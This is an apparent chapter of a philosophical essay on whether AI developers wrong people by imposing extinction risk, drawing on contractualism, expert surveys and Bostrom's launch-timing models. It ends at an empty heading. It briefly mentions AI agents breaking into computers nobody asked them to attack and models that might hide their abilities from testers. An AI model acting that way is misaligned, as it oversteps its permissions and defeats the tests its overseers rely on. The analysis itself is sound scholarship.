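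Complaints are harder to compare when nobody knows who will suffer. Under ex ante contractualism, the strength of your complaint against an act depends on how much the act worsens your prospects, judged before anyone knows the outcome. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this approach with cases of mass vaccination. In a simplified case, suppose that a virus will leave each of a million children with a permanent limp. A vaccine would prevent this but kill one child in 100,000. Each child would exchange a certain limp for a very small chance of death, a trade her parents could sensibly accept. Ex ante contractualism therefore permits the vaccine, even though about ten children will die.

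Under ex post contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends instead on how people fare in the possible outcomes. Some children will almost certainly die, and each of them will have a much stronger complaint than any child with a limp, so the vaccine seems impossible to justify. The ex post objection to ex ante contractualism is that good odds beforehand are little comfort to a person who loses the gamble, and that the planners knew some people would lose.

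Each approach has awkward results. If doctors knew the names of the ten children who would die but couldn't exclude them from the vaccination programme, the ex ante view would condemn the programme, even though the same number would die. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that this makes irrelevant facts about people's identity morally important. The ex post view may rule out many sensible policies. Rüger thinks contractualists should amend the ex post view and reject Frick's, while Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

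The dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualism matters less for extinction than for vaccines. If AI killed everyone, there would be no survivors whose gains could be weighed against the deaths, and the chance that somebody dies would equal the chance that you do. The two views differ more about smaller catastrophes. If AI had a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, your own risk of death would be 1 in 1,000, but the chance that 800 million people die would be 1 in 100. Ex post contractualism uses the second figure, so it would take the risk about ten times as seriously as ex ante contractualism.

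Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that the ex post view isn't hard on developers when the probability of catastrophe is tiny, even though it focuses on deaths. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

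Ex ante, the research improves each citizen's chances by only one in two million. Curran thinks a claim that weak doesn't count against the claim of someone who is about to die. If a child is choking on the other side of a road, you have to cross and help her, even though there is a very small chance that a car will kill you on the way.

In Curran's case, either nobody dies or 100 million citizens do. If each citizen instead faced a separate risk, roughly 100 would die if Arthur chose the patients and 50 if he chose the research. Because the citizens live or die together, Curran's ex post count includes 100 million complaints of death. She discounts each by 99.99995%, the probability that Arthur's choice makes no difference, which leaves each complaint as weak as it was ex ante.

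Curran argues for discounting with another example. An airline wants to shorten many flights by crossing a remote island where one person lives, which creates a tiny risk that a plane falls on him. If his possible death counted in full, no amount of passenger convenience could justify the route, and almost no risky activity would be allowed, which Curran finds hard to believe.

Curran's conclusion about Arthur doesn't transfer directly to AI companies, because Arthur's case concerns who has a claim to his help, and the duty not to endanger people is usually stronger than the duty to rescue them. The island case is closer, because the airline imposes the risk and the islander gets nothing in return. If he can't reasonably object, it is hard to see how someone who faces an equally tiny risk from AI could, at least where other people stand to gain a good deal. This is the best support for the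 developers' reply. A company that added only one in a billion to everyone's risk of death would probably wrong nobody, provided it had a decent reason and took reasonable precautions.

At 10%, the same method discounts each person's complaint by only 90%, so each has the complaint of someone facing a 1 in 10 chance of death. But a strict one-by-one comparison could still favor the developer. Suppose a dying woman has a 50% chance of a cure if AI development continues and no chance otherwise. Her claim is stronger than that of anyone who faces a 10% risk, so the strict comparison would seem to permit the developer to endanger eight billion people for her sake.

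Few people would accept that. One way to avoid it is to hold that endangering people is worse than failing to save them. Another is to adopt the kind of theory that Curran calls partially aggregative, which adds up only the complaints that are strong enough to compete with the strongest one. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then outweigh saving one person from death, but sparing any number of people a headache can't. A 1 in 10 chance of death is surely strong enough to compete with an even chance of rescue, and billions of people face it. So the developer can ignore the number of people at risk only when the risk to each is tiny.

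### One person's limit, and what happens when companies reuse it

Contractualism sets no probability at which a risk stops being tiny. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them.

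Aaronson's 2% limit is separate from his estimate, also about 2%, of how likely disaster is. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls giving that probability to the classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity in pursuit of some pointless goal. He jokes that he took the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends might consider sane (about 50%) and what his other friends might (about 0.1%). He gives a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some causal part. That higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he thinks AI has passed his limit, since AI could play a part in a catastrophe that would have happened without it.

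A 2% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 500 a year, or twenty times HSE's limit for the public. Aaronson treats the Faust parameter as a matter of individual judgment, and he may well be willing to run such a risk himself. But his neighbour's limit might be 1 in 10,000, and they would both die in the same catastrophe. Häggström says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

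Aaronson's 2% is for continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because a company that accepted a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept the same risk for GPT-6, and its competitors could do the same. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. The total risk is then about 18% after 10 releases and about 50% after 34. Four companies that each released three models a year would reach 34 releases in under three years.

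The releases may not be independent. If the 2% mostly reflected doubt about whether models of this kind could be dangerous at all, a few safe releases would remove much of that doubt, and the total might stay close to 2%. But companies release new models because the new models can do more than the old ones, so one safe release is limited evidence that the next will be safe. Keeping the total for 34 independent releases at 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. No company could keep the total at 2% alone, because it would have to know how much risk the others had already added.

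## Expert surveys and the reply that the estimates are unsettled

A 10% risk of extinction is far above any limit that safety regulators use, but so far that figure has rested mainly on one Anthropic employee's opinion. Developers can reply that nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can use the 10% estimate to accuse them of wronging eight billion people. Several research groups have tried to improve on individual opinions by surveying hundreds of experts.

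### What the surveys asked and found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

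The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25% for what appears to be the same survey, so about half of the researchers gave answers between those figures.

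The median has doubled from 5% in 2023, but opinion may have shifted less than that. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how they asked the question. In the new round, 51% did, with the different versions of the question pooled. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds.

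The question also covers more than death, and some of the researchers may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but have no control over it. The median researcher could therefore put each person's risk of death well below 10%. Yet Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026).

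The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked only about deaths. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. The question, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was how likely AI is to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

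A 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies gives each person a 1% risk of death. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, that is about 1 in 7,400 a year. HSE, the British safety regulator, treats 1 in 10,000 a year as the limit for the public, so this risk is above it. If AI progress is slow, the risk would be a fifth as high and within the limit. Both figures are minimums, because a catastrophe that meets the institute's definition could kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

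The third survey produced the highest percentages, but for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody takes extra precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

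In that study, however, "catastrophic" meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a purely financial catastrophe might kill nobody. A million people is 1 in 8,000 of the world's population, so a 21.5% chance of exactly a million deaths would give each person about a 1 in 37,000 risk of dying over five years.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate | Spread |
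|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline or condition | Median 10% | Middle half from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, with slow or rapid progress | Median 2% or 10% | Summary gives medians only |
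| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | By late 2030, without extra precautions | Mean 21.5% for the worst-rated risk | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9–26.4% |

The interval in the last row shows how precisely the Delphi study estimated its panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. Answers varied widely when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it between 60% and 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

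### How far to trust the answers

Frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, but a 10% response rate leaves room for this kind of bias. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest. Their true share would then be about 34% instead of 51%, which is still a third of the field.

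The survey could also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it sampled from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the incidents of 2026.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the questions, which is more worrying. The same researchers expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when all occupations could be automated, they gave 2098. Nobody fully understands why such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart. If experts' forecasts of when AI will be able to do their own jobs are this unstable, their estimates of whether it will end the world are unlikely to be much more reliable.

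We also can't treat 1,580 answers as 1,580 independent pieces of evidence. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models and also got 10%, but warns that the models were probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. Researchers read those polls too, and many of them have presumably never worked out an estimate of their own. 10% is a natural answer if you think something is unlikely but can't dismiss it.

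Low forecasts also need care because, as a reader of Hanania's post pointed out, optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did expect early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. A developer can't use such a forecast to argue that the rules are unnecessary.

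These surveys therefore can't establish how large the risk is, but they are good evidence of what informed people believe. They also show that the fear extends well beyond a few Anthropic employees, so a developer that has never taken the danger seriously can't excuse itself by claiming that hardly anyone in its field did.

### The sceptics' case

There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, and nobody has a tested theory of how superintelligent machines would behave. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check a 10% chance of rain against thousands of similar days, and insurers have records of millions of drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that numbers produced without a validated model or method "carry no authority by themselves". If they announced an 80% chance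 that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because a percentage looks like the result of a calculation.

They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But the usual way to tell good forecasters from bad ones is to set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will be dead. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who considers 10% a reasonable figure, admitting that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

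In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 with a larger study that put extinction from AI this century at 0.38%. The outcomes and dates differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightyfold gap. Véliz suspects that the lower figure is closer to the truth.

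Harford describes one way to make progress: forecast smaller disasters too, and see who gets those right. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, so these forecasters may well get a test. But someone who predicts accidents accurately could still be bad at predicting extinction. The sceptics are right that no existing estimate deserves much confidence.

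Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides this argument into two premises. The first is that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would account for both the investment and the worry about extinction.

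AI researchers don't seem very distracted. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

Even if the complaint is sound, it doesn't help the developers much, because it concerns how journalists, politicians and campaigners should spend their time. A city council that neglects its roads because it is too worried about earthquakes has its priorities wrong, but that doesn't affect whether a builder's tower block would survive an earthquake. People whom AI has already harmed may have claims against the same companies, in addition to any that arise from the risk of extinction.

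### Three senses of risk

The argument about missing track records is more serious, because it may seem to show that nobody can say a risk exists at all. Whether it does depends on what "risk" means:

- The actual risk depends on how the world is, whatever anybody knows about it.
- The risk on the evidence is the probability that the available information supports.
- The believed risk is whatever probability the person acting has in mind.

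A sceptic who says there is nothing to fear is making a claim about the actual risk. If he is right that AI could never cause a catastrophe, then the companies have endangered nobody in this sense. The risk on the evidence could still be considerable, because nobody has yet shown that he is right. A developer who believed the risk was 10% would also still be reckless. But as with the man who sticks pins into a doll, that alone would hardly show that he had wronged anyone.

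Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. If they are right, the actual risk could be large or nil, and the evidence doesn't support any precise figure, including zero. A developer who says he has no idea how dangerous his work is has also admitted that he doesn't believe it is safe.

The accusation against developers is strongest when risk means the risk given the available evidence. If only the actual risk counted, neither the companies nor the people exposed could find out whether a wrong was happening until it was too late to matter. A standard based only on what developers believe would let a company avoid wronging anyone by hiring people who think the risk is low.

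Suppose you are 90% confident that the sceptics are right and that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is nil. You give the remaining 10% to the view that the risk is one in ten. Your overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Even with that much confidence in the sceptics, your estimate is ten times what HSE's limit for the public would allow over ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the 90% and the 10% are invented as well. But you can also run the calculation backwards to find how sure someone would have to be that the risk is nil. Bringing the overall risk down to HSE's limit for the public, about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, would require being 99% sure, and reaching the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable would require being 99.99% sure. Someone who thinks that nobody can know the odds has no basis for being that sure.

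Arguing from uncertainty alone risks proving too much. We can't calculate the odds of an alien invasion either, yet few people think that sending radio signals into space wrongs the world's population. Most people would say they are 99.99% sure that no invasion is coming, and they would be right to. To reject the same confidence about AI, critics need some positive evidence of danger. They have some, since companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and their AI agents have already broken into computers that nobody asked them to attack. This evidence is too limited to yield a probability, but it makes near-certainty that there is no risk hard to defend.

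### Acting without a number

It can be permissible to expose people to a risk that nobody can quantify. Suppose a village opens its first swimming pond. The council has no records from which to calculate a child's chance of drowning, but it can put up a fence, hire a lifeguard and close the pond if there are too many near misses. If a parent complains, the council can defend itself by describing these precautions, and it would be odd to insist on a probability as well.

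HSE's rules for tolerable risks partly work this way, because a company can reduce a risk and keep it under review without a precise figure. A developer could similarly defend itself by pointing to its tests, its pauses and what it has learned from the incidents of 2026. This would be a better answer than "very low", because outsiders can check at least some of it.

But the council's defence works largely because the pond endangers few people. The council can learn from a near miss, or even a death, and adjust its precautions. A developer can learn from an agent that breaks into a company's network, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The council's precautions are also known to work, whereas Altman himself says no company has solved alignment. The less anyone knows about the size of the danger, the more the developer's case depends on safeguards it can't yet show to be adequate.

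### Who has to prove what

Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate, prior to deployment, that the risk is small". He thinks they have utterly failed, and that their present methods can't succeed. The companies test new models for dangerous abilities, but no finite number of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use. A clever enough model might also hide its abilities from the testers. And testing requires company staff to run the model, so some of the exposure to risk comes before the results.

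If nobody can currently meet this burden, Häggström's rule amounts to a ban on more capable models. One worry is that the same rule would have banned almost every other technology. Nobody could have proved in advance that electricity or railways would be safe, and both have killed many people. If their inventors had needed to settle every fear beforehand, we would be much poorer and probably less safe.

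Häggström can answer that he asks developers to show only that one particular risk is small, which is easier than showing that a product is safe. The inventors of the railway could easily have met that demand, because a train can't kill everyone. They could also build one line and see what happened. Drug makers must provide evidence of safety before they sell a new drug, and they still develop new ones. The rule burdens only developers of technologies that might plausibly cause a global catastrophe, and there are very few such technologies.

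However, a reasonable rule would first require critics to give credible grounds for thinking the danger is real, since otherwise anyone could stop any project by announcing a fear. The developer would then have to show that the danger is small. The surveys have faults, but they help critics meet the first requirement. When half of the responding researchers in a field put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more, the worry is credible enough to need an answer.

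The second task falls naturally to the developers, because they chose to start and have the models, the test results and most of the relevant expertise. The experts in the Delphi study similarly rated developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all of the risks. They rated the general public, whom they considered among the most vulnerable, as minimally or moderately responsible.

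Narayanan and Kapoor would place the burden of justification on those who want to restrict AI development, because liberal states should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to banning AI development on the basis of a survey. But the companies are also acting on a controversial belief, that their work is safe enough to continue, and plenty of reasonable people reject it. If the principle protects developers from other people's speculation, it should also give some protection to people whose lives depend on the developers' speculation. Even if a government lacked good enough grounds for a ban, a company could still be wronging the people it endangers.

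### The Trinity precedent

The Trinity nuclear test of July 1945 is the clearest case of people going ahead on an incomplete argument that they would not destroy the world. The physicists who judged it very unlikely that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere also acknowledged the complexity of their argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström cites a 1946 report for this, so the wording may have been written after the test. But if the physicists still wanted more work a year after a successful explosion, their case was presumably no stronger before it.

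Häggström finds an eerie echo in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model "is probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help. It released the model while saying that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

The world's survival after the physicists and OpenAI went ahead gives defenders of the companies little evidence that such gambles are wise, because people can look back on a gamble with everybody's life only if they survived it. The physicists were also better able to assess their risk than today's developers are. They had equations for working out whether one known reaction could sustain itself in air. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting whether the next model will stay under control, so they have to rely on tests that the model may be able to fool.

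## Models of expected benefit

A developer can concede that it has no proof its AI is safe and still claim to be benefiting the people it endangers. The argument is that everyone alive will otherwise die, and superintelligence might change that, so even a large risk could be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how large a risk this argument could justify. His answer is very high, and it shocked people who knew him for his warnings about human extinction.

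### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to a bypass operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. She might die on the operating table, but if the operation succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say this will happen if nobody builds it.

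He is right that the roulette comparison leaves something out. The sleeper would have been safe if the shooter had stayed at home, but people would still die of cancer and old age if every AI company closed tomorrow.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, and leaves future generations for another paper. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The world's life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and its median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate permanently would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, people can expect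 (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one, so launching gives them more as long as x is below about 97%.

The general formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m₀ 1/40 and m₁ 1/1,400. If life is equally good before and after, the formula gives the 97% limit again. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

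A 10% risk of extinction easily passes all of these tests, although spread over ten years it is about a hundred times the risk HSE would tolerate for the public.

The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in 3300 as much as next year. If people instead value each year 3% less than the one before, the effect is the same as adding 3 percentage points to both death rates. The 40 years are then worth about 18 of today's years and the 1,400 about 33, so the limit falls to 44%. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years matter less the more of them a person already has, since few people would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of doubling their remaining life. This makes his recommendations more cautious, but he finds that it doesn't radically change the overall picture.

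### When to operate

Patients sometimes postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's timing model supposes that safety research lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the old rate until the launch. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which research reduces it (if research removes a share g of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g)). The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

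t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative waiting time, the best choice under the model is to launch at once. Otherwise, it is to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This threshold is about 19% if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If research removes half, the threshold is about 3.4%, because another year of waiting reduces the risk by more.

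The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these recommended waits:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The recommended wait is short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished. The table leaves out discounting, which can greatly change the recommended wait. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises it from zero to 29 years.

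In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can examine the real system, then slow down after they solve the easier problems. The best pause in this model often lasts months or a few years. If developers could also choose how fast to reach that stage, in many versions of the model they should go faster than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

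Hurrying now to pause later makes sense only if the pause is likely to happen. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that any lead is currently a matter of months. A company that hurried and then found a rival level with it might well skip the pause. It would also need good tests to know when to end the pause. In Bostrom's model with safety tests, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each test four times out of five.

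Bostrom says that his analysis does not "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and attempts to pause AI development could backfire. The work might move to military projects or less cooperative countries. Hardware might keep improving during a pause and make AI advance more explosively afterwards, or a temporary ban might become permanent. These are good reasons to be careful about how to slow AI down. They are weaker as a defence of a company's own speed, because a company can slow down voluntarily without a treaty or a global inspectorate, though its rivals may overtake it.

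### Why a case for launching some day doesn't justify haste

The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it does not by itself justify the present pace of development, because developers could also launch later. Suppose the risk is 10% today and a year of safety research would reduce it. At the model's annual death rate of 1 in 40, 97.5% of people would live through that year. Launching now gives each person a 90% chance of surviving into the new era. Waiting a year makes that chance 97.5% × (1 − the new risk), which is higher than 90% if the new risk is below about 7.7%. This calculation leaves out the value of the year itself, which is a further small reason to wait.

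Fewer people would die during a one-year wait than in the model. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population and less than a third of the model's rate. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die when they are old. At the actual rate, a one-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk of extinction to below 9.3%. Each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a year of research has to reduce the risk only slightly to offset the 62 million deaths. Over a wait of several decades, the difference between the two rates would matter less, because the people now alive would be older and would die at a higher rate.

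Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If waiting two years would halve a 10% risk, the wait would be well worth it at the actual death rate and just barely worth it at the model's rate.

Bostrom shows that even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the current risk were below m₀/(m₀ + r), leaving discounting aside. If research halved the risk every year, that limit would be about 3.5%. The better the new life would be, the more people lose if the launch kills them, so a larger benefit is also a stronger reason to make the launch safe.

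Some of the benefits might arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if effective anti-ageing treatments were coming soon anyway, it could make sense to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, because most people would still be alive at the end. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that he had examined this possibility only as a variation and never estimated how likely it was. Another asked why he hadn't considered preserving people's brains until medicine could revive them. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity or preservation would be a good reason to delay, but very few people have signed up for preservation and longevity research has been slow so far.

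The race reply, that rivals would build superintelligence anyway, also weakens the argument from benefits. If a company's departure would hardly change the risk, it would hardly change the benefits either. In the earlier example, one of ten companies added 0.2 percentage points to the risk, or 16 million expected deaths. If its work also brought superintelligence forward by three months, and superintelligence ended all deaths on the day of its launch, the company would prevent about 15.5 million deaths, slightly fewer than the expected deaths it added. In practice, new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

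### Growth against survival

The models so far measure benefits mostly in years of life, but developers also promise wealth. The economist Charles Jones compared economic growth with existential risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises. In his model, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction reaches 33% after 40 years. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

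A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of well-being, and doubling that income adds 0.5. Suppose also that AI would double income ten times, making everyone about a thousand times richer. If each doubling adds the same amount, a year of life will be worth 10 units, and people should accept any one-off risk of extinction up to 50%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, ten of them will add about 1 unit, so a year will be worth 6 units and the highest acceptable risk will be about 17%. Further growth would hardly raise that limit, because all later doublings together would add almost nothing.

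Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. In the simplified example, with the less valuable kind of growth, doubling the length of people's lives would raise the limit on acceptable risk from 17% to 58%. More wealth may add little to a rich person's life, but she can enjoy another healthy year as much as anyone. So for people who are already comfortable, the case for accepting a serious risk rests mainly on medicine. Poor people have more to gain from growth, if it reaches them.

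Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed a one-off risk from superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should rationally accept even larger risks. The head of an AI company who badly wants to live for a thousand years may be better served by a much earlier launch than most of the people who would die with him if it went wrong.

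### Whose operation it is

A bypass patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. If a surgeon operated on her in her sleep because he had calculated that she would live longer, he would wrong her, even if his calculation was correct and the operation went perfectly. Developers can use the surgery analogy to show that the stakes are high on both sides, but they haven't asked the world's population for consent, as a surgeon must ask a patient.

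Doctors can sometimes justifiably operate without consent, for example on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die within the hour, because they can't ask her and can't wait. Most of the people exposed to the risk from AI can be asked, and most of them would still be alive if developers waited a year to do so.

One LessWrong reader objected that the paper ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably have the final say, and that someone can still analyse the options to help her choose. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, whatever anyone writes. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, since analysing a trade-off doesn't impose it on anyone. It doesn't cover a developer who uses the paper to justify a launch, because launching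 does impose the trade-off on other people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would most likely find the question absurd. A defender might reply that she is confused about what she really wants, which Häggström calls a kind of paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects giving people radical life extension "at the mere cost of a 95% probability" that everyone dies. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree, because requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban.

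His guess about the average person isn't evidence of what people would decide after thinking it over, and someone with a terminal illness might answer very differently. But the objection doesn't depend on most people refusing. A surgeon who operates on ten sleeping patients, eight of whom would have agreed, has still wronged the other two, and arguably the eight as well.

Häggström also complains that leaving out future generations lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions, since he can say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom did say something like this on LessWrong. He wrote that he would not endorse the restriction to existing people all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out because it might form part of a more plausible view. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in support of speeding up AI development, Bostrom agreed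 that this was plausible.

Living people care about what happens after their deaths, so the restriction may not suit the charge against developers, even though that charge concerns wrongs to people who are alive now. A grandmother may want her town and her language to survive her, and her grandchildren to have children of their own. Bostrom pointed out to his critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

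Even a modest concern for future generations delays the model's optimal launch date. A LessWrong reader modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. In the original model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Sacrificing a tenth of the resulting life expectancy allows about 13 more years of research, which reduces the risk to 16%.

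Other readers objected that the models include only success and death. Superintelligence might instead leave most people alive but permanently powerless against whoever controls it, and some people would consider that worse than dying. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk, though no one knows by how much.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

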